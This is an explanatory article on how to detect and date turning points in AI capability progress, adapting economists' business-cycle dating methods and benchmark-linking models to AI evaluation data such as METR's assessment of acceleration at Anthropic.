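# Detecting turning points in AI progress and choosing the series to date them by

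## What is a turning point in AI progress, and why does dating one need a reference series?

A turning point in AI progress is a lasting change, up or down, in how fast AI systems become more capable. The term comes from economics, where it means the moment an economy passes from one phase of the business cycle to the next, usually into or out of recession. Economists have worked on dating such moments since the 1930s. In AI the problem is new and the data are poor. Tests soon stop being useful, companies release models on their own schedules, and the few available scores often fit more than one account of what happened.

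METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to determine whether AI progress has sped up at one company, and since when. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their central figure is that the scores of Anthropic's models have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes this figure. The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many tests into one number per model. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the figure is right, it depends heavily on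 the choice of scores, models and starting date.

### Benchmarks and saturation

A model, in this field, is a trained AI system such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks that it gets right. A benchmark saturates when the models under comparison all score near its maximum, at which point it no longer tells them apart. The opposite failure occurs at the bottom of the scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, illustrate both. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would each score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the more capable. Its far later o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about short sentences. (The usable range is often narrower than 0 to 100%. Guessing alone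 earns about 25% on a four-option test, and errors in the answer key can put full marks out of reach.)

According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its yearly AI Index, tests meant to last for years now saturate within months, and the leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark built to be hard for AI. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that this leaves many test results but no way to draw a long trend line through them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on skills that matter for AI research, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

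A more serious problem than the short record is that a benchmark score can speed up or slow down when ability does not. If ability grows at a steady rate, the score on any one benchmark will still rise slowly near the floor, climb quickly through the middle and flatten near the ceiling. An analyst who mistook that score for ability would date an acceleration and later a slowdown, both artefacts of the test. Using several benchmarks does not solve this. Ho and colleagues point out that a run of benchmarks that saturate in quick succession may mislead, since the raw scores do not show how far apart in difficulty the benchmarks were.

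### Level shift, slope change and continuous acceleration

Even on a measure that does not saturate, progress can speed up in different ways. A level shift is a one-time jump in capability, after which progress resumes at its old rate. A slope change is a lasting rise or fall in the rate. Under continuous acceleration, the rate keeps rising. Strictly, only a slope change is a turning point. A level shift leaves the rate where it was, and continuous acceleration has no single date to find, because the rate is always changing.

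A level shift, a slope change and continuous acceleration can be hard to tell apart. In an invented series, the best model scores 100 at the start, 110 after one year and 130 after two. Three accounts fit these scores exactly. Progress may have run at 10 points a year throughout, with a single advance adding 10 extra points during the second year (a level shift). The rate may have doubled from 10 to 20 points a year at the end of the first year (a slope change). Or each year's gain may exceed the last by 10 points (continuous acceleration).

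| Year | Level shift | Slope change | Continuous acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| 4 | 150 | 170 | 200 |

They diverge in year 3. But if each score could be off by 5 points either way, their error ranges that year still touch, so a careful analyst would wait for year 4, three years after the supposed doubling.

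Older data would help a little. For the year before the start, the straight line gives a score of 90 and the accelerating curve gives 100, so an old score could count for or against the curve. No old score can separate the level shift from the slope change, because both imply the same earlier scores. Even an analyst who knew that the slope had changed would need more than the first three scores to date the change, because a later, larger change can produce the same scores. For example, the score reaches 130 at year 2 whether the slope doubles at year 1 or triples six months later.

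Real data show similar shapes, sometimes in combination. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, by how well each predicts results not used to fit it. On three of the study's four capability measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, which is a level shift combined with a slope change. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise rate of growth.

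METR's chart of Anthropic's scores has provoked the same dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos, a recent Claude model, with no other change in the rate. But thezvi thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos fit the points quite well if the slope afterwards also rose, to 1.63 times its earlier value. Whether the chart shows a jump or a faster rate depends largely on a few extra points that only the company could supply.

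### Why AI has no recessions to date

The usual way to track AI progress is the frontier series, which gives the best score any model has reached up to each date. The series can flatten but never fall, because the record stands even if new models score lower or a company withdraws its best model.

An economy is different because its output sometimes shrinks. In the classical business cycle, turning points are the peaks and troughs of economic activity. Lenoël and Young (2020), in a survey of turning-point methods for Britain's Office for National Statistics, describe two other definitions. One compares growth with its long-run trend, and the other, the growth rate cycle, identifies periods when growth speeds up or slows down. Only the growth rate cycle applies easily to AI. Even in economics, these definitions are easily confused. The OECD, which publishes cyclical indicators, warns viewers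 of its explanatory video that it uses "recession" to mean a slowdown.

A change in growth is much harder to see than a fall, because a statistician has to estimate one rate before the date and another after it, rather than just check whether the level went down. Each rate is based on a difference between uncertain numbers. For example, if a frontier rises by 10 points a year, the true gain between two records three months apart is 2.5 points. If the earlier score is one point too low and the later one a point too high, the measured gain is 4.5 points, or 18 a year, almost double the true rate.

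AI scores also arrive irregularly, which makes turning points harder to date. National statistics appear every month or quarter, whereas AI scores appear when a company releases a model, and many releases don't set a record. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 came out four months after GPT-4 and scored 1.40 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, against GPT-4's 1.60. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 when the company had already released o1, which scored 2.28. Their data cover 179 models, but a model adds a point to the frontier series only if it beats every earlier one. A slowdown is especially hard to detect because its only sign is a lack of new records, and five months without one may mean that research has slowed or just that no models were due for release.

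A change in how often laboratories release models can look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose the models inside the laboratories improve by a steady 10 points a year. The record score among released models lags behind them by an average of 5 points if releases are yearly, and by 1.25 points if they are quarterly. Moving from yearly to quarterly releases therefore raises the record by nearly 4 points relative to its old path, even though research has not sped up. Epoch AI guards against this effect with an alternative version of each series, in which the score rises in a straight line from one record to the next instead of staying flat between them.

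### The reference series

Analysts who follow several measures will find that they turn at different times. To say which turned early, they need a reference series, the one series whose turning points they agree to treat as the true dates. A leading indicator turns before the reference series, a coincident indicator turns with it, and a lagging indicator turns after it. Gyomai and Guidetti (2012), in *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, call a series coincident if its turning points fall a median of no more than two months before or after those of the reference series. A series with a longer median lead is leading, one with a longer median lag is lagging, and leads of more than eight months form a separate class. The median needs a good number of past turning points, and AI has only one or two candidates, so for now any such label rests on very few cases.

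Whether a series is labelled leading or lagging depends on the reference series it is compared with. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, its pseudonymous writer compared the ECI frontier of the whole industry with that of Anthropic's models alone. The industry frontier bent upwards in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's bent upwards by a similar factor only in late 2025. The same scores show Anthropic about a year late if the industry frontier is the reference series, but make the industry frontier a leading indicator if Anthropic's series is the reference. Its lead of about a year would be long enough for the OECD's class of longer leads.

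The choice of series affects how fast AI progress appears to be. In nostalgebraist's account, each series bends once, and the 2024 bend in the industry frontier was OpenAI's. The late-2025 bend could then be the same advance reaching a second company, and someone who reads the two bends as successive doublings in the pace of one trend would wrongly conclude that progress is running at four times its original pace. METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic's models drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

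A reference series also has to track what people care about. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks don't. He points to OpenAI data showing that the length of real research tasks its models can complete inside the company grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. If real work is the standard, a bend in benchmark scores might be an early signal of a bend in real work or a false alarm, and nobody can say which until the real-work series is much longer.

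Economists have also had to compromise on a reference series. The OECD wanted to predict turning points in gross domestic product (GDP), but its indicators are monthly and official GDP figures are typically quarterly. Until March 2012 it therefore used industrial production as its reference series, which was published monthly and had historically moved closely with GDP. It switched to GDP in April 2012, once its staff were satisfied that they could produce good monthly estimates. A benchmark index is much like industrial production before the switch, in that it is available often and is useful as long as it keeps moving with the capabilities that matter.

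### Who needs the dates

Forecasters need to know when turning points happened because the accuracy of an extrapolation depends on the stretch of data it uses. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through the frontier as it stood in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, since reasoning models were just arriving. Over a longer forecast, the error from a wrong slope would grow each year.

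Some developers' safety policies now call for action once AI progress passes a stated rate, so the date assigned to a turning point can determine when a developer's obligations begin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

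Lenoël and Young observe that economic policymakers need to identify turning points early because their measures take time to work, but the official committees that date business cycles announce their findings months after the event. With AI, governments also lack the data. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most of the research happens within the leading laboratories. METR saw Anthropic's internal scores at the company's invitation, and Anthropic then decided how much of that evidence the public could read.

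## How do economists date turning points and build leading indices?

In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the accepted dates for business-cycle turning points. Its approach goes back to *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946), by the economists Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell. According to *Estimating turning points using large data sets* (Stock and Watson, 2014), Burns and Mitchell found the turning points in a large number of narrow economic series and looked for the month around which they clustered. Often the cluster was so tight that the date they chose could not be far off. When the turns were far apart or formed two clusters, and nothing else settled the date, they chose one near the end of the transition.

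The NBER published its first business cycle dates in 1929. They became more or less official in 1961, when the US Department of Commerce began printing them in a monthly bulletin, though without endorsing them. A standing Business Cycle Dating Committee took over the dating in 1978. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee has never changed an announced date, and no government agency publishes a rival list.

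### How the NBER committee works

The committee looks mainly at six monthly series: real personal income without government transfers, nonfarm payroll employment, employment from a household survey, real consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. It doesn't combine them by formula. In recent decades it has put the most weight on income and payroll employment, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*. For the quarterly dates it also uses GDP and gross domestic income, which measures the same output by adding up incomes.

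The committee defines a recession as a significant fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A shorter fall can still count if it is very deep. In 2020 activity fell for only two months, from February to April, but the committee called it a recession because the drop was so large and widespread.

Most of the judgement goes into reconciling series that turn at different times. In *The business cycle dating process*, Robert Hall, who chaired the committee for its first 46 years, calls this the basic problem of dating a cycle. The committee dated the 1990 peak to July, when real income peaked, but other series peaked in other months. It dated the 2009 trough to June, although payroll employment kept falling for another eight months. It called the 1981 downturn a new recession rather than a continuation of the 1980 one, partly because the main indicators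 had recovered so much in between. The rule of thumb that newspapers use, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, would have missed the 2001 recession.

The price of this care is delay.

| Peak | Announced | Delay (months) | Next trough | Announced | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 |
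| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 |

The NBER's dating committee announces peaks about seven months late on average, and troughs about fifteen months late. The NBER's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* gives the average length of American recessions between 1945 and 2020 as 10.3 months, so most of a recession tends to have passed before the committee announces that it has begun. The recessions that began in 1990 and 2020 were over before the committee announced them. In July 1981 the committee announced that the previous recession had ended a year earlier, and it later dated the next peak to July 1981.

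The committee deliberately waits to announce a peak until it is sure that it would treat even an immediate rise in activity as a new expansion. This policy is sensible for a historical record but unhelpful to anyone who has to act. It also prevents outsiders from reproducing the dates or working out how often such a committee would be wrong, which is a large part of why mechanical rules are appealing.

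### Cycles in levels, in deviations from trend and in growth rates

The NBER dates the classical cycle, but an economy can weaken without shrinking. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* mentions the "growth recession", in which GDP keeps rising, but so slowly that unemployment rises. To date such episodes, economists use either the growth rate cycle or the growth cycle, which is the deviation of activity from its trend.

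In this invented series the trend rises by 2 points a quarter:

| Quarter | Level | Trend | Deviation from trend | Gain in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 105 | 104 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 109 | 106 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 112 | 108 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 113 | 110 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 114 | 112 | 2 | 1 |

Growth peaks in quarter 3. The deviation peaks a quarter later, because the series keeps rising further above its trend while it grows faster than 2 points a quarter. The level has no peak, so an analyst studying a series that never falls has to use deviations or growth rates.

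Deviations need a trend, and nobody observes the trend. If a statistician put it at 1 point a quarter in the example, the deviation would climb to 8 and stay there, and the peak would vanish. The OECD estimates trends with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a formula that picks the trend values τ to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ [(τ_{t+1} − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_{t−1})]²

The first sum is large when the trend strays from the data y, and the second is large when the trend bends. The number λ sets the trade-off, so a higher λ gives a stiffer trend. Gyomai and Guidetti note that at the ends of a series, the filter shifts the timing of the estimated cycle until newer data arrive. This matters most for finding recent turning points, which fall near the end of the series.

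Calculating growth rates doesn't require estimating a trend, so the growth rate cycle is the natural choice for a series that only rises. But growth rates are noisier than deviations from trend, and they measure something different. Gyomai and Guidetti warn that the twelve-month growth rate peaks before the deviation from trend by a varying interval, and that sometimes no peak in the deviation follows.

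### The Bry-Boschan procedure

Gerhard Bry and Charlotte Boschan published a computer routine in 1971 that finds turning points in a single monthly series. It works roughly as follows:

1. Smooth the series, by replacing each month's value with an average over the surrounding months.
2. Mark the local peaks and troughs. In the usual version, a month is a candidate peak if its smoothed value is higher than that of any month within five months on either side.
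3. Make peaks and troughs alternate. If two peaks come with no trough between them, keep the higher; if two troughs come together, keep the lower.
4. Delete turning points that are too close together. A phase, from peak to trough or trough to peak, must last at least five months, and a full cycle, from one peak to the next or one trough to the next, at least fifteen.
5. Repeat with less smoothing, adjusting the dates slightly each time. Finally, search the original series within five months of each surviving date for the true high or low.

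Suppose the candidate turning points are a peak in month 10, a trough in month 16 and another peak in month 22. Each phase lasts six months, which is long enough, but the cycle from peak to peak lasts twelve months, which is too short. The routine therefore drops the lower peak and checks again that peaks and troughs alternate.

Anyone who runs the routine on the same data with the same settings gets the same dates, but different settings can give different dates. Stock and Watson found that the original 15-month average in the first step sometimes gave peaks lower than the troughs paired with them, so they switched to a 3-month average. The minimum lengths also reflect a judgement that Bry and Boschan made in advance about what counts as a cycle. Applied literally, the five-month minimum would reject the two-month recession of 2020, which the NBER accepted because of its depth.

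The OECD uses a shorter version. Its filter has already smoothed the series, so the program can go through the peaks and troughs once, in order, enforcing the minimum lengths.

### Markov-switching models

The main alternative descends from a paper that the economist James Hamilton published in 1989. A Markov-switching model assumes that the economy is always in one of a few hidden states, or regimes, each with its own average growth rate, and that it moves between them with fixed probabilities. In the simplest version growth in period t is

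g_t = μ(s_t) + e_t

where s_t is the regime (expansion or recession), μ is average growth in that regime, and e_t is random noise. The statistician estimates the averages, the noise and the switching probabilities from the data. The output is the probability, in each period, that the economy is in recession.

Suppose that quarterly growth averages 0.8% in expansions and −0.4% in recessions, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point in both. An expansion has a 95% chance of lasting another quarter and a recession has a 75% chance, so expansions last 20 quarters on average and recessions last 4. If the probability of recession was 10% last quarter, the probability for this quarter before any new data is 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 12%. Growth then comes in at −1.0%, which is about 4.2 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, and Bayes' rule raises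 the probability to 37%. A second quarter at −1.0% raises it to 65%.

Bry and Boschan's routine would give either a date or nothing. The model gives an early warning in the form of a probability, which is more useful to a forecaster, but someone must still choose a threshold to get a date from it. After the second bad quarter in the example, a 50% threshold would signal a recession but an 80% threshold would not yet.

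For a series that never falls, the regimes in a Markov-switching model could be fast and slow growth, with both averages above zero. The model assumes that the same regimes recur, and their characteristics are estimated from past switches. If the series has switched only once, there is very little data to estimate them from. Structural-break tests don't assume that regimes recur, so they can allow for a single, permanent change in a rate. Gyomai and Guidetti judged that Markov-switching models would not be straightforward to incorporate into the OECD's system, and the OECD stayed with the Bry-Boschan family.

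### Building a composite index

Both methods work on one series at a time, so dating the whole economy with them requires first combining several series into one. The Conference Board, an American business research group, publishes leading, coincident and lagging indices of this kind for the United States. The coincident index combines four series that the NBER committee also uses: payroll employment, personal income less transfers, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. The leading index combines ten series, including building permits, stock prices, new orders, unemployment insurance claims and consumer expectations.

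The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes* sets out the arithmetic. For most components the monthly change is

x_t = 200 × (X_t − X_{t−1}) / (X_t + X_{t−1})

which divides the change by the average of the two months instead of by the earlier month. An ordinary percentage treats rises and falls unequally, since a series that goes from 100 to 110 and back rises by 10% and then falls by 9.1%. The symmetric formula gives 9.5% both ways. For interest rates, and for series already in percentage form, the Board uses the plain difference, and for interest-rate spreads and some survey indices the level itself.

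Next come the weights. If v is the standard deviation of a component's monthly changes, its weight is 1/v divided by the sum of 1/v over all the components. The weighted changes add up to the growth of the index, i_t, and the Board turns growth into a level by the recursion

I_t = I_{t−1} × (200 + i_t) / (200 − i_t)

starting from 100.

If an index has three components whose monthly changes have standard deviations of 2%, 3% and 6%, the inverses are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. These already add up to 1, so they are the weights.

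| Component | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Weight | Contribution, month 1 | Contribution, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory orders | 99 | 101 | 99 | 1/2 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Stock prices | 197 | 203 | 197 | 1/3 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Building permits | 103 | 97 | 103 | 1/6 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Composite index | 100 | 101.0 | 100 | | +1.0 | −1.0 |

In month 1 factory orders rise by 2%, stock prices rise by 3% and permits fall by 6%. Each is a typical move for its series, so orders and stock prices each add one point and permits subtract one. The index therefore grows by 1%, to 100 × 201/199, or 101.0. In month 2 every component returns to its starting level, and so does the index. With ordinary percentages the index would end at 100.1, even though every component was back at its starting level.

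The sign of the change in month 1 depends on the weights. A plain average of the three changes is −0.3%, because the volatile permits series outweighs the other two. Inverse-volatility weights stop the noisiest series from dominating, but they don't reflect how much a component matters to the economy or how well it predicts a recession.

Finally, the Board adds a constant to each month's growth so that the leading index has the same long-run trend as the coincident index, and rescales the whole history so that the leading index averages 100 in 2016.

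Other ways of weighting can change the dates. Stock and Watson combined the same four coincident series by inverse volatility and by a dynamic factor model, which estimates the series' common movement. Inverse volatility gave employment a weight of 0.49 and industrial production 0.14, while the factor model gave them 0.07 and 0.58. The Bry-Boschan algorithm found mostly the same turning points in the two indices, but its dates for the January 1980 peak were ten months apart.

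### Average then date, or date then average

Stock and Watson call dating an index in this way "average then date". Burns and Mitchell used "date then average", finding a turning point in each series and then looking for the centre of those dates. One series with a huge fall can decide the turning point of an average, whereas dating the series first gives each one equal weight however far it fell, unless the statistician chooses different weights.

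To compare the two approaches, Stock and Watson took 270 monthly American series on production, employment, sales and income from 1959 to 2010. They ran Bry-Boschan on every series and kept the turns that fell within twelve months of each of 16 NBER turning points. For each turning point, they then computed the mean, median and mode of the dates. They preferred the mode, where the dates are most concentrated, because a few late or early series barely affect it. At the trough of March 1991, for example, a small cluster of late turns, mostly in employment series, made the mean about two months later than the mode.

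The mode of the individual dates, weighted by class of series, fell within a month of the NBER's date in 12 of the 16 episodes. Dating each series before combining the results also gives a standard error, typically 0.5 to 0.8 months, based on the spread of the individual dates. Stock and Watson knew of no equivalent for a date taken from a single index.

Nearly all the date-then-average estimates put the peaks of December 1969 and March 2001 significantly earlier than the NBER committee did. For the December 2007 peak, the mode came six months before the official date, with a standard error of only 1.1 months. But the individual series peaked over a span of about a year, and their dates formed two humps. The second hump was almost as high as the first and came two months after the official date. The standard error measures uncertainty about the position of the first hump, so it can be small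 even when there is a second. Burns and Mitchell's rule of taking the end of the transition would have given a date a month or two after the NBER's.

Averaging the series first and then dating the combined index also worked well. Turning points in the inverse-volatility index differed from the NBER's by less than a month on average. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the NBER committee looks at the same four aggregates, so the index and the official dates are based on mostly the same evidence. Expenditure-based monthly GDP overlaps less with those aggregates, and applying the Bry-Boschan rules to it gives no recession in 1980 or 2001.

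For both approaches, Stock and Watson also took as given that a turning point had occurred and roughly when, which nobody knows in real time. They left open how to decide whether one has occurred.

### How the OECD chooses its series

A leading index is designed to predict turning points in a reference series, and a reference series that covers more of the economy is often published later. Until 2012, the OECD used industrial production as the reference series for most countries, which left out construction and services. It then switched to GDP, which includes both but arrives later than most of the leading components. Until GDP is published, the OECD cannot estimate its trend or publish the versions of the leading index that depend on that trend.

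When the OECD chooses leading components, it first requires an economic reason for a series to turn early, even if the series has done so in the past. Gyomai and Guidetti list four acceptable kinds of series: those that measure an early stage of production, such as new orders or construction approvals; those that respond quickly to changes in activity, such as hours worked; those that reflect expectations, such as stock prices and business surveys; and those that measure forces that drive the economy, such as the money supply. The OECD tries to include all four in each country's index, so that the index doesn't depend on recessions always starting in the same way.

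To be practical, a series should cover a broad part of the economy, come out monthly and promptly, go back many years without breaks, and need little revision. These requirements can conflict, since statisticians often revise prompt figures the most.

The OECD then tests each candidate series against the reference series. It looks for an average lead of six to nine months that varies little from one turning point to the next. As a check, it shifts the candidate in time to find where the two series correlate best. That shift should be close to the median lead at turning points. The OECD also counts the turning points that the candidate missed and the extra ones it produced. A candidate with many extra turning points will cause false alarms, and one that missed several past cycles will probably miss the next.

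The OECD scales each component that passes by its typical deviation and then weights them all equally, which has much the same effect as the Conference Board's inverse-volatility weights. It also delays the components with the longest leads so that all the components turn together. This makes the index's turning points sharper but loses some of the earliest warnings.

### The record of leading indices

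The Conference Board estimates that its leading index turns about seven months before the economy does. A single bad month means little, so the Board has a rule for when to treat a decline as a warning. The version in The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index for the US Edged Up in July* (2026) requires both that the index has fallen over six months at an annual rate of more than 4.3% and that the six-month diffusion index is at or below 50. The Conference Board's *How to Compute Diffusion Indexes* scores each component 1 if it rose, 0.5 if it hardly moved and 0 if it fell, then multiplies the average score by 100. If seven of ten components rose, one hardly moved and two fell, the diffusion index would be 75.

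The index did badly after 2022. In July of that year The Conference Board (2022) called a recession around the turn of the year "now likely", but none came. The Board still expected one in January 2024, when its *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024) forecast that GDP would shrink in the second and third quarters. It withdrew the warning a month later. By then the index had fallen for 23 months in a row, according to Kitco's *Leading economic index no longer signals US recession* (2024), but six of its ten components had risen over the previous six months. The NBER's list has no peak after February 2020.

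The rule gave another recession signal in the spring of 2025. Albany CEO's *Conference Board Leading Economic Index for the US Inched Down in May* (2025) reported that the index fell by 2.7% in the six months to May, or about 5.3% at an annual rate. Part of the fall came from a downward revision of April's figure. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index for the US Declined in June* (2025) reported the signal for a third consecutive month, and the August reading triggered it too. But GDP growth reached 4.4% in the third quarter, according to The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index for the US Declined in Both October and November* (2026).

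This time, when the rule signaled a recession in May, the Board announced that it did not expect one, and none followed. But the rule loses most of its advantage over a committee if the people who run the index have to decide which signals to believe.

The false alarms may have occurred partly because the economy changed while the index's components stayed the same. Four of the ten components concern manufacturing, and consumer pessimism repeatedly lowered the index without a recession following. In RISMedia's *Forward-Looking Indicators Stay Flat in September* (2026), the Board's Justyna Zabinska-La Monica describes an economy that depends less on consumer spending and more on business investment. If she is right, a fall in consumer expectations is weaker evidence of a recession than it used to be.

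The Board can replace components that stop working, as it did in 2012, when it changed three of the ten. One change was to replace the money supply with a new credit index in the data from 1990 onwards. The Board expected the new version to predict better, based on its performance after 1990, especially around the 2008–09 recession, but those data were already known when the Board made the changes. The index's published history therefore looks better than the record of the index people were using in 2007. The evidence is also thin, because the index begins in 1959 and the NBER has dated only nine peaks since then.

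Data revisions are another problem. Some components are not yet available when the Board publishes, so it fills the gaps with statistical estimates. Even the coincident index, which is meant to show the present, is revised after publication. RISMedia reported growth of 0.3% for September 2026. A month later, RTTNews' *U.S. Leading Economic Index Unexpectedly Falls In October Amid Fewer Building Permits* (2026) reported 0.1% for the same month.

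The Conference Board also recalculates the index's whole history once a year, which can shift its level without changing its growth rate much. In *Leading Economic Index for the US Inched Up in April* (2026), the Board put the index at 97.4 and warned that figures published after the June revision would not be comparable. The revised series put July at 99.5. Comparing the two figures directly would give a rise of 2.2% in three months, but the Board estimated a rise of 0.2% over the six months to July.

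## How can benchmarks that saturate be joined into one long series?

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so a weighted average of them does too. An economic index doesn't have this problem because its components, such as payrolls and factory orders, have no upper limit.

Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, computes such an average as one step in estimating how much companies could gain from AI:

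I_t = Σ ω_k b_{k,t}

Here b_{k,t} is the best published score in area k at time t, between 0 and 1, and ω_k is the area's weight. Language understanding has a weight of 20%. Mathematics, coding, the use of software tools, and specialist fields such as law and finance have 15% each, while images and long documents have 10% each. The weights add up to 1, so the index can't exceed 1. It rose from 0.520 in 2022 to 0.748 in 2024, or about 20% a year, and at that pace it would reach its maximum in the second half of 2026. Before then its gains would shrink as scores on individual tests approached their maximum, and the index would show a slowdown even if the models were improving as fast as before.

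Barr also gives a version that starts at 1.00 in 2020, reaches 1.62 in 2024, and is projected to reach about 2.49 in 2027. If 1.62 corresponds to 0.748 on the original scale, perfect scores in all seven areas would give only about 2.2, so the projected value could not be reached unless someone changed the tests. The conversion is rough because the base year is 2020 in one place and early 2024 in another.

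Barr plans to replace the index's benchmarks as they saturate. The best model had already scored 100% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so the test could no longer measure further gains. Once the five leading models average more than 90% on a benchmark, a harder one replaces it. The analyst links the old and new versions of the index over a 90-day overlap, as statisticians do with consumer prices when the basket of goods changes.

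Linking works less well for test scores than for prices, where a 2% rise means much the same in either basket. Suppose the best model scores 90% on the old test and 45% on its replacement. To avoid a sudden drop in the index, the analyst multiplies the new scores by 2, so each percentage point on the new test moves the index by two points. If the replacement were harder and the same model scored 15%, each percentage point would move the index by six. The slope of the index after the link therefore depends on which test the analyst picked, and a routine change of benchmarks could look like a turning point. To correct for this, the analyst needs an estimate of how much harder the new test is.

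### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together, on one scale. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- C_m is the capability of the model, a single number that applies to every benchmark.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, in the same units as capability.
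- α_b is the slope of the benchmark, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope is how fast scores rise with capability. It is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go quickly from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a gentle slope.

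The equation comes from item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who took different tests. Examiners usually apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because many benchmarks publish only a total score. They expected scores to rise roughly linearly with capability except where a test is far too hard or far too easy, and the S-curve approximates that shape. A straight line that flattens abruptly at 0% and 100% fits their data about as well.

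Take an easy benchmark with difficulty 0.5 and a hard one with difficulty 3, both with a slope of 2. Model P has a capability of 1.5 and model Q has 2.5. On the easy benchmark, P scores σ(2 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = σ(2), or 88.1%, and Q scores σ(4), or 98.2%. On the hard one, P scores σ(−3), or 4.7%, and Q scores σ(−1), or 26.9%. The same gap in capability is worth 10 percentage points on one test and 22 on the other. Two later models, R and S, continue the series:

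| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 88.1% | 4.7% | 46.4% |
| Q | 2.5 | 98.2% | 26.9% | 62.5% |
| R | 3.5 | 99.8% | 73.1% | 86.4% |
| S | 4.5 | 100.0% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

Capability rises by 1 at each step, but the average score on the two tests rises by 16 points, then 24, then 11. Averaging therefore doesn't remove the false acceleration and slowdown that a single benchmark produces.

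### How shared models link two tests

In practice an analyst has only the scores and must work back to the capabilities. If s is a model's score on a benchmark, the equation can be turned round:

C_m = D_b + (1/α_b) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Log odds are the logarithm of the odds of success. Suppose the analyst knows the difficulty and slope of the easy benchmark but nothing about the hard one. Models P and Q have been tested on both. Their scores on the easy benchmark give capabilities of 1.5 and 2.5. On the hard benchmark their log odds are −3 and −1, so a gain of 1 in capability raises the log odds by 2, which means the slope is 2. The log odds reach zero at a capability of 3, half a unit above Q's, so the difficulty is 3. Model R has been tested only on the hard benchmark, where its score of 73.1% gives log odds of 1 and a capability of 3.5. The analyst can now compare R with an old model that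 was tested only on the easy benchmark.

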